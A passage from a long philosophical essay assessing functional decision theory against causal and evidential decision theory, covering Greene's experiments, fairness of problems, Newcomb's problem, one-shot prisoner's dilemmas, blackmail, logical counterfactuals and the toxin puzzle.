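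Causal theorists don't have to accept this, though many people will find it attractive. They can accept Greene's results about which theory to have before the forecast and still take both boxes after it. Similarly, a doctor can use a drug trial to decide which treatment to start without concluding that a patient who has already recovered should take tonight's tablet.

### Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham

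Several philosophers had already proposed theories designed to make rational people more successful, and Greene assesses three of them by his own standard. He wants a theory that at least recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

Gauthier's proposal, as Greene restates it, is that an agent should do something now if following a plan that included doing it had the highest expected utility at an earlier time. But Gauthier does not specify the earlier time. A plan to one-box is best before the forecast and a plan to two-box is best after it, so the proposal recommends one-boxing only if we evaluate the plans before the forecast.

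In Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice", an agent resolves to follow a plan when she recognises that it is best, and later she acts on that resolution. If she hears about the predictor in time, she will resolve to take one box and then take it. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she learns about the predictor only when she is standing in front of the boxes, so she has made no resolution and takes both.

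Meacham's cohesive decision theory avoids this difficulty because it appeals to what the agent would have bound herself to do, given her initial beliefs. Greene says that we must read the theory causally, because the evidential version recommends not smoking. But a causal agent with no evidence would bind herself to one-box in Newcomb's problem only if she thought it likely enough that the forecast was still to come. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor makes the forecast at noon on 1 July 2017, and let t be her initial probability that this time has not yet passed. Committing to one-boxing gains her about $1,000,000 if the forecast is still to come and loses her $1,000 if it isn't, so she should commit only if t is more than about 0.001.

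It is hard to say what probability someone with no evidence should give to being located before a particular date. If the forecast took place close to the earliest time she might exist, t could be below the threshold. Cohesive decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes, although people with a one-boxing theory would still be the ones who got rich.

In 2013 Greene had proposed his own theory, inceptive maximization, which recommends acting on the plan that was best at the beginning. By 2018 he thought FDT might solve Meacham's problem, because an agent following FDT chooses the output of a decision function, regardless of when the forecast was made. He left that question to later experiments.

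Greene's approach doesn't support everything FDT recommends, however. It leaves out cases like Meacham's, in which the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her decision-making. FDT still recommends one-boxing in these cases, but its supporters can't appeal to his experiments to justify that recommendation.

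### Fair problems

Any theory will look bad if the world punishes people for following it, as when a demon kills everyone who follows CDT. Greene compares this to a trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive a flu treatment. The patients on the placebo would do better, but nobody would conclude that the treatment doesn't work. He therefore excludes problems in which the conditions for reward or punishment make essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem is acceptable because the predictor responds only to whether the agent will take one box.

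Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor rewarded its followers and punished everybody else, they would do very well, but this would be no reason to adopt the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They claim that FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in all fair problems, and say they know of no fair problem where it systematically loses to a rival.

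Both conditions rule out the demon and allow Newcomb's problem, but they are not equivalent. Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem. She doesn't care which theory they follow, so Greene's condition seems to allow this. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition excludes it, because the reward is for behaviour in a different dilemma. Their condition therefore depends on where one dilemma ends and another begins. In counterfactual mugging, the agent wins $10,000 on tails because of what she would have done on heads. Their condition counts this as fair if heads and tails are parts of one dilemma, but not if they are separate dilemmas.

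MacAskill objects that the class of fair problems is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their definition is informal and give an example that causes trouble for it. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who chooses the same act as the copy. FDT agents will always lose this game, while CDT and EDT agents might win. The outcome depends only on what people do, so the game seems to meet the definition, but it is clearly unfair to FDT. For a fair comparison, they would compare an FDT agent's results in this game with a CDT agent's results in a game that punishes matching a copy of a CDT agent. They don't know a general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent one that is unfair to another.

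Schwarz's Procreation case also shows why the definition of fairness matters. Among men whose fathers followed FDT, those who follow CDT have no children and get 100, while those who follow FDT have children and get 60. FDT seems to lose here. Yudkowsky and Soares could call the problem unfair, since a son's existence depends on his father's behaviour as well as his own. But FDT recommends having children because the father's and son's choices are connected. If that connection is close enough to guide the son's choice, it is hard to see why we should ignore it when deciding whether the problem is fair.

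The idea of a fair problem has some use even without a definition, since we should clearly ignore the demon when judging a theory and count the rest of its record. But no one can test claims about how FDT does across all fair problems until someone can tell which problems are fair without first checking whether FDT does well in them.

### Whether performance presupposes a theory

Even if everyone agreed on a list of fair problems, they would still need a way to measure how well each theory does. Caspar Oesterheld argues in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT* that there is no agreed measure, even for a single problem. He thinks finding one is probably as hard as finding the right decision theory, because each plausible measure corresponds to a plausible theory.

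In Newcomb's problem, for example, each theory comes first by its own measure. If we measure an act as EDT does, by the average winnings of people who choose it, one-boxing wins. If we measure it as CDT does, by how much more or less the same person would have had if she had acted differently, two-boxing wins by $1,000. If we measure how things would go with a different output from the agent's decision function, we have adopted FDT.

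Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, extend the objection to other ideas of success. They are responding to people who say we can choose between CDT, EDT and newer theories by picking the one that gets the most utility, and they consider four things that doing well could mean:

- *Avoiding choices that are certain to leave one worse off.* Everyone should do this, but a great many different ways of deciding manage it.
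- *Doing well in the long run.* Some methods are certain to approach the best possible performance eventually, but only if the agent can keep trying and can recover from any mistake.
- *Having done well in the past.* A good record is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it work before is still present, and the record alone can't establish that.
- *Recommending what already seemed right.* If we are supposed to judge acts by their consequences, the fact that an act seemed right beforehand is not a further reason to choose it.

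*Winning isn't enough* concludes that we also need principles accepted for reasons other than performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. One reader objected that nobody believes performance settles everything. But the essay's main point requires only that people sometimes say "this theory wins" as though no further assumption were needed, and supporters of FDT often do.

The best reply to the objection begins with the fact that we don't need a decision theory to know who gets rich in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers agree that they will usually leave with $1,000. Greene also doesn't assume EDT or FDT when he calculates the effects of having a particular theory. He uses the ordinary notion of cause and effect, and a causal theorist can check his results. So the claim that adopting a one-boxing theory before the forecast makes people richer isn't circular.

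However, the experiment can't show that we should vary theories rather than acts. Greene defends varying theories by saying it would be odd for rationality to be an obstacle, which relies on what seems plausible about rationality, not on anyone's winnings. Clifton and DiGiovanni say we need an additional principle of this kind. Results can still be a reason to prefer one theory, but only for people who accept the principle.

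Sometimes a theory's followers do worse, by the theory's own measure, than they could have done. We can identify this kind of failure without choosing between the rival measures. Wells's light is an example. By EDT's own calculation, an EDT agent who has not yet looked would be $2,000 better off, on average, if she looked and then took the box for free. The CDT agent who would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer before the predictor examines her is in a similar position.

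These failures are informative, though defenders can argue about how serious they are. A theory's success by its own measure is much less informative, because it is easy to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT agents would never want to change their theory in fair problems, but this doesn't show that anyone else should adopt FDT.

### The rock with $9 painted on it

If we set these difficulties aside and simply count dollars, could any theory do best in every problem? The LessWrong post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that none could. LDT, or logical decision theory, is a name for the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT.

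The argument is based on a game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what she named. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose one of the players is a rock with "$9" painted on it. An LDT agent who knows this can do no better than to name $1, so the rock gets $9. But when two LDT agents play each other, they are in identical positions and can get at most $10 in total, so neither can expect more than $5. The rock therefore does better than an LDT agent in the problem "play this game against an LDT agent".

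The post generalises this to any agent, X. There are two possibilities:

- X always names $1 against the rock. Then consider the problem of playing against X. The rock gets $9, while X can expect at most $5 against itself.
- X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, and gets nothing when it does. Then consider the problem of playing against the rock. X averages less than $1, while a rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1.

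So for every agent there is a problem in which something else does better. An agent can try to escape this by being unpredictable. Yudkowsky has suggested accepting an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other player gains nothing by making it. Against the rock, this means naming $1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time, so that the rock averages slightly less than $5. But the agent then averages only about $0.56, and the second possibility applies.

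Several readers replied that the game against an LDT agent is unfair because the payoff depends on how a player came to demand $9, not just on the demand. An LDT agent gives in to a natural rock, but not to a robot that someone built to demand $9 because rocks do well. The author answers that if playing against LDT agents is unfair, it is misleading to call LDT the best theory for fair problems, because those problems then leave out every game against an LDT agent.

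The author seems right that supporters of FDT can't exclude every game against an agent like themselves, since cooperating with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma is one of their main examples of FDT's success. But they can distinguish between playing against one particular agent and playing against a copy of oneself. In the second game, LDT agents probably get $5 each, while two rocks with "$9" on them get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to convert the game of differing from an FDT agent's copy in a similar way. If we allow only the second game, an agent who names $1 against rocks and $5 against her copies does as well as possible in both of the problems the proof relies on.

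That agent will have trouble elsewhere, because other players can profit by sending her rocks. If she refuses to give in to rocks that others send, she must distinguish them from natural ones, and she will lose money whenever a sender refuses to back down. How well her policy works depends on who else is playing and what they can find out about her.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory can do best in every possible setting, and Greene suspects that none does best even in every problem that meets his conditions. A supporter can still say that her theory does best on average, but then she has to say how much weight each problem gets. FDT agents, for example, will do better where many accurate predictors offer money to one-boxers, and worse where many sons face the Procreation problem.

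## What timeless and functional decision theory imply

How FDT agents fare in a given world depends on what they do there, and their supporters promise some attractive behaviour. Yudkowsky wrote that TDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and, under certain circumstances, cooperate with each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares added that FDT agents pay the driver who rescued them from the desert, resist blackmail and form successful voting coalitions.

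Someone who accepts FDT need not do all of this, because a decision theory only turns beliefs and desires into a recommendation. The same theory can recommend cooperating with one stranger and defecting against the next. Each behaviour described above depends on further facts, some of which rarely hold.

### Taking one box

TDT reaches its verdict in Newcomb's problem as follows:

1. The agent draws a causal diagram of her situation. Besides physical events, it includes the outputs of computations whose results she doesn't yet know.
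2. She represents her own decision as the output of one of these computations.
3. She draws an arrow from that output to whatever depends on it. One arrow goes to her act and another to the forecast, because the predictor worked out what this computation would produce.
4. She sets the output to "one box", follows the arrows and calculates the expected payoff. She then does the same for "two boxes". Whatever the arrows don't reach stays fixed.
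5. She chooses the output with the higher payoff.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who follows timeless or functional decision theory expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one. This result depends on her model including an arrow from the output of her decision procedure to the forecast. If she leaves the arrow out, the forecast stays fixed whatever she chooses, and she takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends.

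Nozick's version of the story does not require the predictor to model the agent's computation. MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the predictor only has to do better than chance, which it can do in many other ways. It could go by whether the agent is Scottish or English, or by her past behaviour. It could also paint the transparent box her favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

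Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by stipulating the arrow in their version of the problem. Their predictor has an accurate model of the agent, whether in its head, on scratch paper or on a computer. Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing against other kinds of predictor. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

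The July 2026 post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that the right choice in Newcomb's problem should depend on how the predictor makes its prediction. If Scots tend to take one box and the predictor goes only by nationality, a Scot who realises this can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Scots who still take one box overestimate the predictor's abilities.

That seems right when the agent knows the predictor's method. When she doesn't, FDT favours one-boxing more often than MacAskill's objection suggests. Let r be her probability that the forecast depends on her computation and so matches her choice. If the forecast doesn't depend on her computation, the box's contents are the same whatever her computation produces. The arithmetic is then the same as in Ninan's case, where an agent thinks her choice might affect the box. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing if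 r exceeds 0.001.

An agent who knows only that the predictor has an excellent record can hardly be 99.9% sure that it isn't modelling her. Even if most predictors don't run her algorithm, the small chance that this one does is enough for timeless and functional decision theory to recommend one-boxing.

The predictor who relies on past behaviour is also less of a problem for FDT than it seems. If the agent has faced the same problem before and followed FDT, her earlier choices were outputs of the same function, so they depend on it just as a simulation would.

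*Pragmatic FDT* describes an exception in the other direction, in which the predictor runs a simulation but the agent can tell whether she is inside it. Her best policy is to take one box if she is simulated and both if she is real. So even against a predictor that models her, FDT recommends one-boxing only if she can't outwit it.

### Cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Hofstadter's idea was that players who know they are equally rational should expect to reach the same conclusion, and should therefore cooperate. Suppose the agent's payoffs are:

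| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| She defects | 3 | 1 |

If both players certainly run the same decision function, she gets 2 if it outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect", so FDT recommends cooperating. Now let q be the probability that the other player runs the same function. Otherwise, he chooses independently of her and cooperates with probability k. The expected payoffs are:

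Cooperate: 2q + (1 − q) × 2k

Defect: q + (1 − q) × (1 + 2k)

Compared with defecting, cooperating gains her 1 if he runs the same function and loses her 1 if he doesn't, whatever he chooses. If q is the probability that he runs the same function, her expected gain from cooperating is 2q − 1, so cooperating is better only if q is greater than 1/2.

The comparison no longer depends on the probability k, so an FDT agent has no reason to cooperate with someone merely because he is likely to cooperate. If she meets someone who cooperates with everybody, she defects and gets 3.

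Soares warned against a similar misunderstanding in a 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Some people hoped that a powerful AI that didn't care about humans would still leave them a share of the universe, for the same kind of reason that copies cooperate. Soares replied that agents who follow these theories cooperate when it gets them more of what they want, not because they are especially friendly.

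The threshold of 1/2 comes from these particular payoffs. With the prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares use in their example, cooperating gains $999,000 if the other player runs the same function and loses $1,000 if he doesn't, so q only has to exceed 0.001. Their example therefore makes cooperation look easier to justify than it is when there is less to gain.

Two people will rarely have grounds to put q above 1/2. Few people have heard of FDT, and fewer use it to make decisions. If one stranger in a hundred uses FDT, and the agent knows nothing else about the other player, q is at most about 0.01 and defecting is worth 0.98 more than cooperating.

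FDT gives people no reason to cooperate merely because they often behave alike. Two sisters may usually make the same choices because of how their parents raised them, but FDT ignores this correlation because their upbringing is a common cause, like the lesion in the smoking case. FDT does take account of a friend who predicts one sister well and cooperates only if he foresees that she will, since his choice also depends on the output of her decision function. The pairs most likely to meet this condition are people who know each other very well, and they usually have other reasons to cooperate.

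Even two committed followers of FDT will defect if they meet as strangers, because each puts q below 1/2. Each then gets 1, when both could have had 2. Telling each other about their theory may not help, because someone who plans to defect gains by claiming to follow FDT. Computer programs can sometimes solve this problem by reading each other's code, but people cannot.

### Choosing the same volunteer

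Agents may also need to agree on details that the theory leaves open. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can't communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, but volunteers get nothing. If the agents all have the same information and no way to randomise, they must all make the same choice, so their best option is not to volunteer.

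Now give each agent a different serial number. An FDT agent who evaluates whole policies can adopt one such as "volunteer if you are number 1", which makes 999 people rich. But "volunteer if you are number 2" is just as good, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. The agents succeed only if they all break the tie in the same way. If each of them picked a number at random, the chance that nobody would volunteer is:

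0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The way FDT is stated raises another difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version that evaluates policies, but their main formula evaluates a single act given what the agent has observed. loops thinks agents following that formula would treat choices made with different serial numbers as independent, so none of them would volunteer.

An FDT voter can likewise treat her decision as settling what everyone who reasons exactly as she does will do. That may be a good reason to vote if there are 10,000 such people, but if she is the only one, FDT and CDT imply the same choice.

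### Paying the driver

FDT's verdict that the hitchhiker should pay the driver depends on how the theory handles her knowledge that she has reached the city.

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the problem. In an ordinary causal diagram, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it yet. In FDT's diagram, reaching the city is downstream of the output "pay", because the driver wouldn't have taken her if he had foreseen a different output. But she can see that she is in the city. If she keeps this observation fixed, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. If she sets it aside, with a 99% accurate driver and a loss of $1,000,000 for being left to die, the expected losses are:

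Output "pay": 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Output "don't pay": 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

The post separates this question from whether the agent should ignore evidence about what led to her choice, as a causal theorist does. There are four combinations:

| | Keep the observation | Set the observation aside |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore evidence about what led to the choice | Don't pay | Pay |
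| Use that evidence | Don't pay (this is EDT) | Pay |

Supporters of FDT can get the verdict they want by defining the theory so that the agent sets the observation aside. But an FDT agent who follows the same rule in MacAskill's Bomb case sets aside the sight of the bomb and takes the left box. The rule also isn't enough to get every related verdict. In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi, an agent who follows the post's formulation of FDT pays only with the help of a separate commitment.

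The driver also has to be judging what she will do. If he goes by how well she dresses, the rescue doesn't depend on her function's output, and FDT recommends keeping the money, as it does if she has a perfect poker face. *Pragmatic FDT* suggests that appearing trustworthy might be the best option for an ideal agent, but that a human hitchhiker may not be able to do this. She would have to become genuinely willing to pay, perhaps by concentrating on how grateful she is. FDT recommends this because she can't fool the driver, so it supports a much narrower kind of honesty than many people hope for.

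### Refusing blackmail

Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and will otherwise do the agent $1,000 of harm. Once she has received the threat, CDT recommends paying, assuming that he will carry it out and that nobody will learn what she did. FDT compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing. Let d be the probability that a blackmailer who would threaten a payer would have left a refuser alone. The expected costs are:

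Policy of paying: $100

Policy of refusing: (1 − d) × $1,000

Refusing is better only if d is greater than 0.9. More generally, d has to exceed 1 minus the ratio of the demand to the harm. In Schwarz's example, paying $1 would avert ruin. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when d is above 0.999999. Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer who is that easy to deter, but nobody could be so confident that a real one would be deterred.

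Paying may also encourage the blackmailer to come back. If it would lead to a total of five $100 demands, a policy of paying costs $500, and refusing is better once d exceeds 0.5. But CDT counts the later demands too, because the first payment causes them. Much of the ordinary advice against paying blackmailers is based on this effect and doesn't need a new decision theory.

d is high only if the blackmailer can foresee how the agent will respond and has something to lose by threatening a refuser. *Pragmatic FDT* illustrates both conditions with criminals who can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses wastes their effort and may bring in the police. They therefore predict each company's response and attack only those they expect to pay, so a policy of refusing keeps a company safe. By contrast, a criminal who sends the same email to a million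 people hasn't predicted how any of them will respond. If he would carry out his threats anyway, d is close to zero and FDT recommends paying.

Refusing to pay blackmailers can be the better policy even if the agent loses more by refusing each time she is threatened. Suppose 95% of blackmailers can tell that she would refuse and leave her alone, while 5% threaten everyone. Her policy costs $50 on average, half as much as paying would. But every threat she receives comes from the 5%, and she loses $1,000 each time when she could have paid $100. She refuses for the same reason that an FDT agent takes the box with the bomb, although she loses much less.

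A blackmailer can try to exploit this reasoning by irrevocably committing himself to threaten everybody and carry out his threats, so that he can no longer be deterred. Whether FDT recommends paying him depends on why he made the commitment. If he made it because he expected people like the agent to give in to committed blackmailers, a policy of refusing them as well would have stopped him, so d may still be high. If he has a violent temper, or learned from threatening other people that it works, her policy would have made no difference. The same question arises about whoever sent the $9 rock. The agent has to know the blackmailer's history before she can work out what FDT recommends, and he has a strong incentive to lie about it.

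### Telling threats from deterrence

Like the blackmailer, the hitchhiker's driver makes a demand and responds to what he expects the agent to do. FDT doesn't need a special rule about threats to distinguish the two, because the driver leaves an agent known to refuse in the desert, whereas the blackmailer leaves her alone.

Outside thought experiments, this difference can be hard to see. Suppose a neighbour says he will sue the agent for $1,000 unless she pays him $100 for a fence she broke. If he would sue anyone who damaged his fence and didn't pay, she should pay. If he makes claims like this only against people he expects to settle, and would otherwise have let the matter drop, FDT may recommend refusing. He would use the same words and ask for the same amount in both cases.

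FDT can also recommend making threats. A policy of punishing trespassers may keep them away, so a landowner who follows FDT might carry out a punishment that costs him money and no longer does him any good. He considers this deterrence, but a walker who believes the path across his land is public considers it a threat, and she may follow FDT in refusing to give in. Each expects the other to adjust, and if neither does, he punishes her and both are worse off. Under FDT, each should choose the policy with the best results, but the theory has no rule for deciding which of them should adapt to the other.

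In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent suggests that FDT may be a way of clarifying ambiguous games. He thinks people go wrong about accurate predictors because they formalise the problem badly, and that game theorists would get the right answer given a full specification. *Pragmatic FDT* likewise argues that a predictor who responds to what an agent would have done is effectively another player. This view fits blackmail quite well, since most of the difficulty there is in establishing who can foresee what and who can commit first. The claim that FDT agents resist extortion holds only when the threatener responds to their policy.

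### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

FDT depends on which physical processes run the same algorithm, for example whether a predictor or fellow player runs the same one as the agent. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the second calculator works out the sum and then negates the result. If the sign means "positive" there, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

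MacAskill thinks nothing about the calculators themselves settles which description is right. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation. Whether it runs the agent's algorithm would depend on how its outputs are interpreted, and she should take one box if it does and both if it doesn't.

*Pragmatic FDT* replies that she doesn't need to choose an interpretation. Two processes are equivalent for her purposes if she can match up their inputs and outputs in a way that lets her predict each process from the other. The foreign calculator passes this test whatever its minus sign means, because it will show −7336 if the ordinary one shows 7336.

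A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives a similar answer, using two programs in a prisoner's dilemma. One is written in C and the other in "c", an imaginary language that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. The first program can prove that translating between the two languages never changes a program's behaviour, so it can infer that if it cooperates, its twin does too.

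These replies deal with the calculators, but MacAskill has a second worry. If any way of matching a process's states to an algorithm's is allowed, one process may count as running many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. To imagine a different output, she would then also have to imagine a different economy, which could change her decision for no good reason.

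*Pragmatic FDT* therefore considers only matches that the agent can find, test and gain from. Familiar tests include comparing the code, trying many inputs to see whether the two processes' outputs ever differ, and checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. Nobody has proposed a match of this kind between a person's brain and the economy. One could probably construct a match by observing both and pairing their states afterwards, but it would be useless for predicting either.

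This is a good answer in practice, and it allows for partial matches. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer and differ in everything else. But the post accepts that the recommendation depends on how good the agent is at finding matches, and that two people in the same situation may therefore get different advice.

### Where the verdict switches

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice can change for trivial reasons. Suppose a physical state, like the lesion, makes people take one box and also causes the opaque box to be full. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the state causes the box to be full through a person, who examines the state, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts in the money. FDT's supporters would presumably now recommend one-boxing. MacAskill finds it arbitrary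 that adding a person to the causal chain should matter so much.

One could also make the physical state gradually more complicated until it amounted to a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation from taking both boxes to taking only one.

*Pragmatic FDT* accepts that there are switches and says they occur wherever a useful match appears or disappears. CDT has switches too, because a small change to a machine can determine whether pressing its button causes anything. The expected payoffs also change smoothly for an agent who is unsure what kind of predictor she faces, since r can rise gradually.

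But a causal theorist can find out whether the button works by pressing it. If MacAskill is right that there is no fact about which algorithm a process runs, no similar test can show where FDT's switch should be. So the objection is weak unless his argument about the calculators also succeeds.

A commenter on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* applies this kind of test to the essay's example of the gene test and the simulation. Because the simulation's errors always coincide with the gene test's, the simulation can't be responding to FDT's recommendation, so FDT recommends two-boxing against both predictors. On this view, whether a predictor "simulates" the agent matters less than whether its output would follow hers.

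### Supposing that a function had a different output

FDT has a harder problem even when it is clear which processes run the agent's function. Given her beliefs and observations, the function's output is as fixed as the answer to 6288 + 1048. Suppose it is "one box". To evaluate two-boxing, she has to ask what would have happened if the function had produced "two boxes", which means supposing that a mathematical truth is false.

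A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles, which *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the 2020 paper by Levinstein and Soares, does not fully supply.

In standard logic, a contradiction implies everything, so if the agent adds "my function outputs 'two boxes'" to facts that imply it outputs "one box", she can deduce both that the million is there and that it isn't. MacAskill tries to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Since the laws of physics rely on mathematics, he ends up imagining a world without atoms, where no choice has any value.

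A program that reasons by proof can be misled by statements about options it won't take. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that becomes certain it will take a particular option before it has finished deciding. The statement "if I take the other option, something terrible will happen" is then true in the logician's sense, because its first half is false. The agent relies on it and takes the option it was certain of, so its certainty turns out to be justified.

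In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (jessicata on LessWrong, 2026) argues that nobody will ever solve this problem. The title refers to the fable in which some mice agree to hang a bell on the cat but can't say how to do it. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes that a program's output on a given input differs from what it really is. If the program finishes, the standard systems of mathematics Taylor considers can refute that supposition by working through the program.

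Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical, but Taylor thinks it is philosophical. She argues that the problem is difficult, impossible or badly posed, and says she thinks it is badly posed. If FDT needs counterfactuals that don't exist, then it has no adequate definition and doesn't recommend one-boxing or anything else.

She criticises only the formula in the 2017 paper, not TDT, UDT or evidential versions of the idea, so one response is to replace the impossible supposition with ordinary conditional probability. The agent would ask how much money she should expect if she learned that her function outputs "two boxes". *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* explains why supporters of FDT can't easily accept this. Learning that her function outputs "smoke" would also make the agent expect to have the lesion, so the revised theory would recommend not smoking. Supporters could count only what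 her output indicates about other algorithms, but the problem would return if the lesion worked through an algorithm that checks for it.

Another response is that every theory supposes impossible things about a deterministic agent. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a customer who sues a robot for taking an hour to deliver a pizza. The customer says the shortest route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot replies that it would have taken six hours. The robot's program made it impossible to take that route, so nothing that actually happened can prove the reply wrong, yet the reply is obviously absurd. If we can make sense of the customer's claim, perhaps we can make sense of FDT's suppositions too.

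Schwarz answers that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms developed causal theories that never appeal to impossible propositions. A causal theorist can suppose that the robot took the other route without supposing that its program stayed the same. A commenter on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replied by questioning whether there is a fact about which of the worlds where an agent acts differently is closest to ours, as Lewis's approach requires. That may well be a problem for causal theories, but it is still easier to reason about a world that is hard to identify than about one that contradicts itself.

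A more constructive approach begins with the agent's ignorance. Until she finishes deliberating, she doesn't know what her function will output, so each output is possible as far as she can tell. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes drawing the diagram from the probabilities an agent gives to mathematical statements before she knows whether they are true. These probabilities might come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, had already proposed constructing the counterfactuals by erasing information. The agent would need a way to forget facts she already knows, and *Operationalizing FDT* has no definite method for this. Its formulation also still relies on intuition at one step.

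*Pragmatic FDT* tries to avoid impossible worlds by relying on whether two programs give matching outputs over a range of inputs, which is an ordinary question with a true answer. An agent who finds a match chooses the policy that would be best if the match holds, weighting the result by her probability that it does. If she finds no useful match, she follows CDT. The post sketches this for exact copies and faithful simulations, where the agent cooperates or takes one box. For two sisters, or a blackmailer and his victim, her choice depends on whether she can find a match she has good reason to trust.

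## Whether people and AI systems that accept a theory act on it

People who accept FDT might not do what it recommends, even if everyone agreed about what that is. A person can say that FDT is correct, use it to work out what to do, or behave as it recommends, without doing the other two. For example, someone who defends FDT in an online argument may still pay a blackmailer, while someone who has never heard of FDT may refuse to pay out of stubbornness.

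### What a kept promise shows

Suppose the hitchhiker reaches the city and hands over the $1,000, as FDT recommends. She may have paid because she accepts FDT, but she may also believe that promises are binding, worry about her reputation, or pay her debts out of habit. To find out, we would have to vary the case. Assume that a reputation for cheating would cost her more than $1,000, and that she otherwise cares only about money and survival unless morality moves her:

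| What moves her | Driver foresaw her choice, nobody will find out | Driver went by her clothes, nobody will find out | Driver went by her clothes, everyone will find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| FDT | Pay | Keep the money | Pay |
| A duty to keep promises | Pay | Pay | Pay |

The situations in the first two columns are rare in ordinary life, because people seldom know exactly why someone trusted them and can seldom be sure that nobody will find out what they did. In the third column, all three motives lead to the same act.

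Acts can be ambiguous even when a thought experiment specifies every detail. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define a decision theory by the calculation an agent performs. They add a variable representing the agent's decision rule to the usual causal diagram. This rule determines what she does given what she sees. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) imagines changing the rule, not just a single act, and sets aside what she has observed. In the diagram she uses, changing the rule also changes every copy of it.

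Setting observations aside is a separate choice from the other differences. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it does this and "updateful" if it doesn't, which gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
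| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Five of the six theories recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so seeing someone do this rules out only ordinary CDT. Even seeing all three choices wouldn't distinguish EDT from updateful FDT, or FDT from updateless EDT. EDT and updateful FDT give different advice about the letter in XOR blackmail. FDT and updateless EDT seem to differ only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers think are badly defined.

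MacAskill pointed out that no human brain could carry out these calculations, so nobody has a decision theory if having one means performing them from moment to moment. A person who accepts FDT can still use it occasionally to check a choice, pick rules of thumb, or decide what to resolve in advance. Her conduct will then depend on how good her rules are and whether she keeps her resolutions.

### The toxin puzzle

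The proposal to treat FDT as a "great commitment" assumes that people can bind themselves merely by deciding to. This is not absurd, since people who resolve at night to get up early often do.

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a harder case. An eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She will get the money in the morning and is then free to change her mind.

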